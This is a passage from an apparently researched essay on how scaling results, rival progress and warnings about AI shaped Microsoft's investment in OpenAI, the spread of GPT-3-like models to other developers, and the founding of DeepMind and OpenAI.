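By January 2018, a Microsoft manager was telling Altman that he couldn't find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The best argument for paying was Zander's worst case, in which OpenAI would leave for Amazon's cloud, bad-mouth Azure, and then produce a big innovation that Microsoft's competitors would share. Scott wasn't sure that keeping OpenAI friendly was worth the money.

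Eric Horvitz, one of Microsoft's most senior AI researchers, suspected that OpenAI's project on the video game Dota was "motivated by a need to show how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted to demonstrate why everybody should worry about AI's power. Horvitz had tried to interest Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, in AI that would extend human intellect instead of beating it, and hadn't sensed much enthusiasm. Horvitz was a sceptical outsider guessing at other people's motives, and Altman had pitched the project to Nadella as a route to research breakthroughs. But if Horvitz was right, OpenAI had asked Microsoft to pay for a demonstration meant to warn people about AI.

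Here, famous people made very large claims about AI to a rich company that already took the subject seriously, and they didn't get a deal. This is only one refusal, and the request would have lost Microsoft a lot of money. But it fits the entry rule, under which a high value for success isn't enough if the company can't see how its own spending would lead to that success.

### "Very, very worried"

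Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind, and he explained why in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, on 12 June 2019. The email became public through the Google antitrust case (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Much of it is blacked out.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed over game-playing stunts. The laboratories had since trained language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy, using the infrastructure they had built. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in model training, he "got very, very worried".

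Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, which Scott called the template, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own copy because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had about a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models before Microsoft caught up.

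Scott could already see the results in those products. Google had just gained 10 percentage points on a measure Microsoft used to compare search engines' answers to questions. Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day, saying it explained why he wanted the deal. That month Scott and Hood asked the board to approve $1 billion. According to GeekWire, which covered Scott's testimony in 2026, the memo warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, because Microsoft lacked the people and the experience. Scott also wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload",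 a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build, as Google's own researchers already did for Google.

The unredacted parts of the email contain no scaling law and no forecast of what more compute would achieve. Scott plainly thought that scale mattered, but he had learned this by watching a competitor and struggling to copy one of its models. Publication did contribute. Google's paper didn't let Microsoft catch up, but it gave Microsoft a specific model to copy, and the six months that took showed Scott how far behind the company was. The usual worry, that published recipes help competitors catch up, misses this effect.

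Fortune (2019) reported the deal on 22 July. OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling the results. The money went to OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns. Hood thought the cap mattered little, noting that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", and expected the main return to come from Azure revenue.

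Altman said in the press release that creating AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". According to GeekWire, Scott and Hood wrote about Google, talent and Azure in the memo.

### Did Altman bring the scaling-laws paper?

Nadella's later recollections give scaling a bigger role. In October 2025 he told the technology talk show TBPN that Altman had come to him in 2019 and said "we think this scaling stuff works". The quote comes from the show's transcript of highlights, in which Nadella names no paper. TBPN Digest's written summary of the interview, *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), says Altman cited "the scaling laws paper" and lists Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever as co-authors. Amodei was one of Kaplan's co-authors but Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was not, so at least one detail was misremembered or misreported.

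Nadella did mention a paper himself the following year, at Microsoft's Build conference. In the transcript of Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he says he got into all this when "the scaling laws paper" excited him. He adds that the partnership came about when OpenAI said it would put a lot of computing power into transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and the GPT models. (The transcript prints part of this under an interviewer's name, but it is clearly Nadella's answer.)

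Kaplan's scaling-law paper came out in January 2020, six months after Microsoft agreed to invest its first $1 billion in OpenAI, so the paper's publication can't have caused that investment.

Altman may have shown Nadella unpublished results. This is plausible because OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in four sizes in February 2019, and the larger versions predicted text better. Anyone at OpenAI could have drawn a rough curve of performance against size by then. Or Nadella may have confused a sales pitch he heard in 2019 with a paper he read in 2020, an easy mistake to make six years later.

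He has also told the story differently. WIRED asked him in 2023 when he realised that this stage of AI would be transformative, and he said it was the step up to GPT-3, which turned out to be good at coding although OpenAI hadn't trained it only on code. "That's when I became a believer," he said (quoted in OnMSFT, 2023). But GPT-3 came after the investment and partly because of it. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

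Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott drove the decision after concluding that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella remembers him saying "you're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. Nadella also said that it "was not that hard to convince anyone that this is an important area". If he is right, Microsoft's leaders already believed in 2019 that AI was important, but disagreed about whether OpenAI and its method were a good way to spend the money.

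"We think this scaling stuff works" answers that kind of doubt. It gives no numbers, as a formula would, but it is more specific than the claim that AI will be important. An investor who believes it has reason to expect money to produce better models. Horvitz remembers an even less formal version. He told GeekWire that at one of the first meetings about working together, Sutskever sketched on a whiteboard how OpenAI was going to build AGI. Horvitz found the company's plans perhaps unrealistic and "not as scientifically based". Looking back, he said that Microsoft's researchers hadn't yet grasped how far the same methods would go with more data and computation.

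If Altman did show Nadella a scaling curve, he did so in private, so a rule against publishing scaling laws would not have affected the meeting. A laboratory that wants a billion dollars will show its best evidence to a potential investor, whether or not it ever publishes that evidence.

### A theorem from inside Microsoft

The second claim about a research result involves a different kind of mathematics and later spending. In 2021, Microsoft researcher Sébastien Bubeck and mathematician Mark Sellke wrote "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry". According to GeekWire's 2024 history of AI at Microsoft, the paper helped convince Nadella and other senior leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure.

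The theorem is about how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. If there are n training examples, each described by d numbers, a model with roughly n parameters can usually fit them all, just as n unknowns are enough to satisfy n equations. But such a model may be erratic between the examples, so that a change to an image too small for anyone to notice completely changes the model's answer.

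Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small L means a smooth, robust model. Bubeck and Sellke proved that any model with p parameters that fits noisy data more closely than the noise should allow must have, leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd / p)

To keep L near 1, a model therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs just to fit the data.

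MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. About 60,000 parameters might be enough to fit it, but at that size the formula gives L ≥ √784 = 28. The bound drops to about 3.2 with 4.7 million parameters and reaches 1 only at about 47 million. These figures are rough, and too high for real images, whose pixels don't vary independently.

The argument for the formula uses isoperimetry, the property in the paper's title, which holds for many kinds of high-dimensional data. Isoperimetry implies that a smooth function of a random input almost always gives a value close to its average. The probability that a smooth function chosen in advance matches the random noise in n training examples is therefore only around e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to match the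 noise, p has to be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the theorem.

Unlike Kaplan's scaling law, which is a curve fitted to experiments, Bubeck and Sellke's law is a proof that a model below a certain size can't be both smooth and a near-perfect fit to its training data. It doesn't guarantee that a model above that size will be any good, and it doesn't include compute, so an executive couldn't use it to estimate what another billion dollars would buy. It also applies only when a model fits its training data closely enough to memorise the noise. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once and don't fit it that closely, so the theorem doesn't directly describe the models Microsoft was paying for.

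The scaling-law result might have persuaded people anyway. GeekWire describes its lesson as the need to train models with many more parameters than anyone had imagined, which is easy to remember and sounds as if it had been proved. Within a year, though, the Chinchilla results showed that the advice to add parameters was poor without a matching increase in training text.

Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, called the paper a "major, major moment in this whole AI journey" and the poster child for why research had become so important to big technology companies. He was speaking three years later, about a success for the kind of research his own division does. GeekWire doesn't say which spending decision the paper changed or by how much, and its reports on the Musk documents don't mention the paper. Those documents mostly concern the OpenAI deals, so they could easily omit a decision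 about data centres. The claim that the paper changed Microsoft's spending is believable, but there is very little evidence for it.

Even if Lee is right, publishing the theorem probably didn't matter. Bubeck worked at Microsoft, so the company's leaders would have heard about the theorem anyway.

### Why the sums kept growing

The order of events limits what each result could have caused.

| Date | Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI | Result or product made public |
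|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | | BERT |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | |
| January 2020 | | Kaplan's scaling laws |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | |
| May 2021 | | Bubeck and Sellke's theorem |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | |

The March 2021 deal is the first that Kaplan's published paper could have influenced, but GPT-3 was also out by then, and Microsoft had licensed it exclusively in September 2020. Nadella's "believer" remark is about GPT-3. This suggests that seeing GPT-3 work persuaded Microsoft more than the scaling-law formula did, though the evidence is again one man's memory.

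Microsoft's plan to invest $10 billion in OpenAI predates ChatGPT. Nadella was discussing an investment of that size by April 2022. In an email that month, which GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it was giving up computing power that its own AI teams wanted and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI.

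Revenue also mattered more by this stage. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before the next investment. By January 2023 Microsoft was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, although Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

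Microsoft went on to spend far more than the first $1 billion. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running the models, would pass $100 billion by June of that year.

### A formula, a rival or a business need?

Commercial need is the easiest motive to document, but it explains Microsoft's change of mind the least. Microsoft wanted to take customers from Amazon in 2016. In January 2018 it still wouldn't pay, even though it feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. Commercial need can't explain both that refusal and the later investment unless something else changed in between.

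Google's progress had changed, and the evidence is strongest that this persuaded Microsoft. Scott described that progress in a private email five weeks before the deal, with details his readers could check, and he and Hood repeated the point to the board. McLaughlin and Holmes's *How Microsoft's Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance* adds background from three employees, who said Microsoft had been slow to turn its AI research into products. Google's AI groups appeared to be producing more value.

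OpenAI's offer also changed, which makes Google's effect on Microsoft's decision harder to isolate. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit offering publicity in return for a discount. In 2019 Microsoft got exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence to the technology, a share of the profits and an effective veto over major corporate decisions. Microsoft paid over three times the list price of the computing it had refused to subsidise, but got something much more valuable. It might have accepted those terms in 2017, before BERT existed.

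Microsoft's money probably went to OpenAI mainly because of the belief that scaling works. Scott's alarm about Google was a reason to spend on large models, but Gates's plan to build them in-house would have met the same need. By Nadella's account, Microsoft chose OpenAI because it had confidence in OpenAI's approach, and Altman's pitch may well have contributed to that confidence. Without that confidence, Microsoft might have built its own programme more slowly, while OpenAI looked elsewhere for the computing power to train GPT-3. That could have delayed GPT-3 and what followed by months or years, but no document supports a more precise estimate.

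Scott reacted to results, but claims about AI's importance could still have had an indirect effect. He wrote that the "scale of their ambition" was driving OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain to redesign everything from chips to data centres. If the people running those laboratories were ambitious because they expected AI to transform the world, that expectation helped to produce the results that frightened Microsoft.

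Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, thinks Microsoft's investment then spurred others to invest, as Google's models had spurred Scott. "Once you've shown it can be done," he told GeekWire in 2024, billions more flow to OpenAI's competitors and the rate of progress goes "way up", which he thought was terrific for humanity.

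## How much did scaling results speed up rival developers?

Myhrvold's claim about OpenAI's competitors concerns developers who could build large models. In 2020 the best placed were Google and DeepMind, a London laboratory that had the same parent company as Google but ran its own research. Publishing OpenAI's results helped to create a race if it made those two go faster, but it mattered much less if both were already working towards large models.

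Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on this question in 2022, mostly during a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, summarises the results. Diffusion here means the spread of the ability to build a given kind of model from one developer to others. Cottier wrote case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

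DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, didn't come out until May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

### What the rivals were missing

Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by finding people with the right engineering experience. He estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. His 90% interval for the total is $15 million to $130 million. Meta's copy cost about $6 million in all, because by then there were better chips and more public software for large training runs.

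EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteers, copied many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper but lacked the money to train a model as large. According to Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews, the group was ready to give up by December 2020 because it couldn't get enough chips. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, then offered free computing in return for help testing its hardware, but a global chip shortage delayed the order. EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. GPT-3, then about two years old, was nearly nine times as large.

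Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. Rethink Priorities concludes that before GPT-3 they lacked the insight that models like it would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling them up would be so predictable. If so, OpenAI's publications were most useful to developers who could already afford to act on them. The entry rule implies the same, since a better chance of success doesn't help a developer who can't pay the cost.

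However, the study estimates only the combined effect of GPT-3 and the scaling laws.

Publishing the settings that developers choose before a training run, such as the number of layers and how fast the parameters change, had a smaller effect. Cottier estimated that publishing all of them saves an imitator 8% of the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3, with an interval of 1% to 20%. He estimated that the Chinchilla scaling law saved far more, cutting the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

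### Six months, or eleven?

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He also thought that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws, somebody else would have discovered one or the other within about six months, with the same interval.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who built Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind would therefore have built something like Gopher anyway, perhaps later or with fewer chips.

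Irving's move to DeepMind makes the effect of publication harder to measure. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that shortly after joining, he circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling up language models. So the case for scaling reached OpenAI's main rival through a new employee, probably before the scaling-law paper came out. Cottier said he couldn't tell how much of the six months came from each of three sources: insider knowledge like this, the GPT-3 paper, and the publicity that followed.

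He separately estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. To get this figure he averaged three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date of a model like GPT-3 | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Months added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
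| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | | | 10.9 |

The first estimate extends the trend in compute across AI models until it reaches GPT-3's total, about 3 × 10²³ operations. Cottier gave it a low weight because the trend describes a typical model, and GPT-3 was the most expensive of its time. He noted that the largest language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted, as Google's chatbot Meena had in January 2020. To correct for this, he looked for the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was only two months after GPT-3 came out. The last estimate rests on an offhand comment by someone who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory.

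The result depends heavily on the trend for typical models, which contributes 7.5 of the 10.9 months even though Cottier thought it was the wrong kind of trend for a record-breaking model. Dropping it and scaling up the other weights to compensate lowers the average to about five months. The final interval of 5 to 17 months also excludes two of the three central estimates, 2 months and 25 months. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider.

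The researcher addressed the effect on rivals more directly, guessing that without GPT-3, other laboratories would have turned to scaling about a year later. A year is twice Cottier's central estimate but well within his interval.

All these figures are one person's judgments. Rethink Priorities warns that many of the conclusions rest on logical arguments and intuition instead of hard evidence, and that the cases are few and all of one kind. The figures still help to rule out extreme answers. Irving's remark suggests that OpenAI's papers made some difference, but DeepMind was already working on a large model, so the papers probably didn't bring such models forward by as much as five years.

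### A deliberately dull paper

OpenAI tried to limit the attention the GPT-3 paper drew. An employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper, though only by months, partly out of concern about a race towards AGI. Cottier put the delay at four months. The employee said that staff had then decided to "release just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI didn't publish a blog post to go with it.

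This seems to have worked for about seven weeks. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected users online access to GPT-3 through a service it planned to sell. In mid-July those users started posting their results. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July and found that the rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 every three hours. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked for the year in the week of 19 July. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 producing working software.

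The GPT-3 paper had already described the same model in far more detail, but most people took notice when they saw it do something. Cottier accordingly ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerator in his case studies, ahead of free computing from sponsors and open-source software. However, he was very unsure whether the July excitement changed decisions at any particular company. Google's researchers could have learned about the model from the paper without the publicity, and a count of tweets doesn't show who read them.

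Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 researchers had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do". He thought this prejudice had usefully slowed progress and was angry that OpenAI had destroyed it. Yet at the time he was trying to build an open copy of GPT-3 so that safety researchers could study it.

### Would someone else have found it?

A Chinese company had published much of the formula more than two years before OpenAI did. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, all at the search company Baidu, trained models on larger and larger portions of the same data. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In each case the error followed a power law:

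error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task, and β, a negative number, sets how fast the error falls as m grows. Theorists had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that four times the data cut the error by at least half. The measured values were mostly much closer to zero. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, so ten times the text cut the loss by only 14%. Better model designs lowered the error at every amount of data but didn't make it fall faster as data increased.

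Hestness and colleagues wrote that such curves could help developers set targets, estimate compute requirements and decide how much data to collect, and that their results showed "the importance of continued computational scaling". In September 2019, four months before Kaplan's paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* extended the approach to predict error from model size and data size together.

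Anyone who read the research literature could have learned by the end of 2017 that language models improved predictably with scale, but no rush followed. Baidu, which had published the result, built a model comparable to GPT-3 only after OpenAI did. This is some of the best evidence that publishing a scaling formula isn't enough to start a race. But 2017 differed from 2020 in other ways. Hestness and colleagues tested an older type of network on fairly small datasets, the improvements they measured looked expensive, and chips were slower. Kaplan's paper covered a much wider range of compute and gave advice on how to allocate it.

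In the summer of 2020, some people who were worried about AI risk argued about whether OpenAI's work had made things worse. One of them thought large models were coming regardless. NVIDIA had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had trained a 17-billion-parameter one, apparently to test some software. In this person's view, companies would keep building bigger models because they worked better, so OpenAI's head start was "at best a handful of years".

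The reply was that people often ignore an obvious opportunity for a long time. Many companies could have built a neural network like AlexNet years before it transformed image recognition in 2012. When the reply was written, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) even as large as Microsoft's, let alone GPT-3. Google had announced a very large model, but it used only some of its parameters at a time. The reply added that a delay of a few years could decide who got to advanced AI first.

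The silence was misleading, because DeepMind had already been scaling up language models for months. It trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but didn't publish the result until December 2021. The number of announcements is therefore weak evidence of how many developers are at work, especially when the leading ones keep their best models to themselves for a year.

DeepMind's secret work supports the view that someone else would have made the same discovery, but it doesn't show how much later, because Irving and his memo had come from OpenAI and the extra resources came after GPT-3. Baidu came closest to an independent discovery but didn't act on it.

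### The argument from unused hardware

There is also an argument that speeding up was good, or at least less bad than it looks. This "hardware overhang" argument was common at OpenAI in its early years. Suppose nobody will spend more than $1 million on training a model, although chips get cheaper every year and companies could afford far more. If one developer then spends $100 million, its model gets a hundred times as much compute as any earlier model, and society has to cope with a huge jump in ability. If developers had raised their spending in smaller steps, people could have studied each model before the next one arrived, and there would be less room for a sudden jump.

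On this view, keeping a scaling law secret or neglecting it is dangerous, because the gap between what developers could build and what they do build keeps growing until somebody notices. Publishing the law closes the gap earlier, while it is smaller.

Some people in the same 2020 discussions objected that spending more now makes later progress smoother only if developers run into limits before they reach dangerous AI. Otherwise, the spending just gets them there sooner. Scaling can also add hardware as well as use up what exists, because a boom can persuade companies to build chips and data centres that they otherwise wouldn't have built. CoreWeave, for example, planned to buy more NVIDIA chips to rent to people training large models, and it wanted EleutherAI's help to learn what those customers would need.

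A former OpenAI researcher who looked back on the argument after GPT-3 thought that the benefit had been real. He guessed that it was larger than the benefit of the extra safety research people could have done in those years if progress had been slower. He still thought the argument had been wrong overall, because other harms were larger, including the time the AI safety field lost to grow. His comparison is also a guess, but it shows that the disagreement depends on what a lost year would have contributed. Losing a year mattered little if safety research in 2018 was achieving little, but it mattered much more if the year's main value was that the field would have entered the boom with more people and experience.

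None of this bears on whether OpenAI sped up its rivals. The argument assumes that it did.

### Developers outside the United States

By the autumn of 2022, Cottier knew of ten developers or partnerships besides OpenAI that had built models similar to GPT-3. Three were American (Google, Meta, and Microsoft with NVIDIA) and three were Chinese (Baidu, the server maker Inspur, and Tsinghua University with the start-up Zhipu). The other four were DeepMind in London, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and BigScience, an international project with French public funding. Cottier was 85% confident that every such model so far had come from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, working alone or with a university or state body.

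In their papers, the Chinese developers state what they were responding to. *PanGu-α* came out in April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3. It presents a set of Huawei models with up to 200 billion parameters and describes their design as "inspired by GPT-3" and by preliminary experiments.

Inspur's model is a better test of the scaling laws' influence, because its makers cited them as well as GPT-3. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2021) begins with Kaplan's finding that performance steadily improves with model size, data and compute, before turning to GPT-3, which it calls a milestone. It also cites Kaplan's paper on the risk that training becomes unstable if the model processes too many tokens between parameter updates. Inspur trained the model, which has 245 billion parameters, on 2,128 GPUs.

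A citation in an introduction is weak evidence of cause, since researchers routinely cite well-known work to support a decision they have already made. Inspur's training choices are better evidence. It trained its largest model on 180 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, or 84% of GPT-3's total. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute would have been a model of roughly 47 billion parameters trained on 940 billion tokens. Inspur's model was five times that size, which is the kind of mistake Kaplan's advice encouraged. The published law may have helped draw Inspur into the race and also led it to waste much of its compute. Inspur trained its two smaller models on 300 billion tokens each, the same number as GPT-3, which again looks like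 copying.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is one of the few entrants who have said publicly what moved them at each stage. Yu Lili interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) in May 2023, the month his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named the new company. He had been convinced since his student days, around 2008, that AI would change the world. High-Flyer owned about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Liang said that when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it became clear that the field would need a lot of compute. In 2021 the fund built a cluster of about 10,000 chips for 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million. He began hiring for what became DeepSeek at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT took off.

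Liang had therefore been convinced of AI's importance for more than a decade before he spent money on this scale. He learned from GPT-3 what to buy, and he decided to build a team around the time ChatGPT was released. When he tried to pass his belief on, he failed to convince one of his business partners. According to Fortune (2025), which cites the *Financial Times*, the partner recalled that Liang couldn't explain his plan for the 10,000 chips beyond saying that he wanted to build the cluster and that it would change the game. The partner didn't take him seriously and assumed that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

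Liang's account warrants caution. He gave it after ChatGPT had made his purchase look brilliant, and he attributed the purchase mainly to curiosity. He had also increased his number of chips tenfold before GPT-3 existed, so he might have made the next tenfold increase anyway, though perhaps not within two years. Yu doesn't record him mentioning Kaplan's formula.

### What ChatGPT did at Google and Meta

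After GPT-3, Google's researchers wanted to scale up much faster than their managers did. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when they declared a "code red" over the threat to the business. They then merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and had the combined group work on the models that became Gemini.

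Meta went through something similar. Its researchers asked for more resources after GPT-3, but its leaders weren't interested, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, doubted that scaling would lead to real scientific progress. The researchers had to scrape together their own computing power, which is consistent with Meta taking two years to publish a copy of GPT-3. After ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, regretted staying out and committed the whole company's resources to catching up.

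Hao concludes that no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher likewise told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without a clear account of what the technology would be good for. Liang's cluster is a partial exception, but he paid for it with his own fund's money.

This seems to clash with Cottier's finding that GPT-3 sped up both Google and DeepMind. Both can be true if GPT-3 influenced what researchers worked on and ChatGPT influenced how companies spent their money. Google was already scaling up when it announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. But Google hadn't yet reorganised the company around the effort or rushed to sell the results. ChatGPT persuaded executives to do so because it threatened Google's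 revenue, which scaling laws and research models had not.

ChatGPT explains only part of the response, however. Google could answer within months because its researchers had spent two years building large models, partly in reaction to GPT-3. ChatGPT was also a product of scaling. Some of its effect on rivals therefore came indirectly from the research that convinced OpenAI to build large models, though OpenAI could have acted on its own scaling curves without publishing them.

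This also helps to explain why estimates of OpenAI's effect differ so much. One critic guesses that the company brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, compared with Cottier's estimate of six months. Cottier compares what happened with a world in which OpenAI kept its papers to itself, which isolates the effect of publishing a result. The critic imagines a world without OpenAI, so that guess also includes the effect of building GPT-3, selling access to it and making its successor popular.

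### How many developers are there now?

The number of frontier developers in 2026 depends on how "frontier" is defined. The research group Epoch AI tracks models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 took. Early examples from 2023 were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, from a start-up founded in 2022. Epoch searches for newer models from Microsoft, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance, among others, and uses high benchmark scores to find large models from lesser-known laboratories.

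The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that might pose systemic risks. In projecting future model counts, Epoch AI warns that regulators who rely on such thresholds will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, the number of developers above it therefore tends to grow as computing gets cheaper, whether or not anyone publishes another persuasive result. If it rises with the largest training runs, far fewer developers qualify. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that experiments might cost billions within five or ten years, giving a small number of companies and governments a big advantage. The amounts of hardware now involved suggest a move in that direction. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, with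 as much computing power as 2 million NVIDIA H100s.

The followers have still stayed close. Outsiders waited 23 months for a model as good as GPT-3 with parameters they could obtain, and even then they had to apply to Meta for them. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable parameters were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's test was narrower than Cottier's, so the two lags aren't strictly comparable. The leading downloadable model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which was called Zhipu when it helped Tsinghua University build a rival to GPT-3 in 2022.

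## Did warnings about AI lead people to found AI companies?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of a small circle of people who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously when few others did. Their histories are the strongest evidence that telling people AI is important leads some of them to start AI companies. Altman has said that a prominent person who warned about AI influenced him, and the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public many of the emails in which Musk and Altman planned the laboratory.

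### How DeepMind found its first big investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning for about 20 years that advanced AI would kill everyone, but he started out wanting to build it. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes a self-taught teenager enchanted by the singularity, a hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him then, recalled that Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else was smart enough to create AGI. He came to see the danger as he learned how hard it would be to make such a system friendly. His earliest essays and talks therefore told people that AI was a big deal because of its promise, and his warnings came later.

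People who tell DeepMind's history often credit one of those early talks with inspiring Shane Legg, who founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The story is plausible but second-hand. Legg was already working in AI at Goertzel's company, so the talk could have changed what he hoped to build, but it didn't bring him into the field. By 2008 he had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*.

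Yudkowsky's other contribution is better documented. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Yudkowsky knew Thiel because Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which existed to spread and study his ideas. So the message that AI is important had helped to interest an investor, although the private introduction wasn't itself such a message and the founders had already decided what they wanted to build.

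DeepMind's founders might have found the money elsewhere. Musk was another early investor (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). Still, few investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan to build AGI, and Musk may have been easier to persuade because Thiel was already involved. Without the introduction, DeepMind would probably have been delayed rather than never founded, though this is a guess.

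Competition with a rival can't explain why DeepMind was founded, because hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI then. A belief in AI's importance contributed to the founding of all three companies, but competition contributed least to DeepMind's.

### "Someone other than Google"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than they are. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, and in October he made the remark about "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

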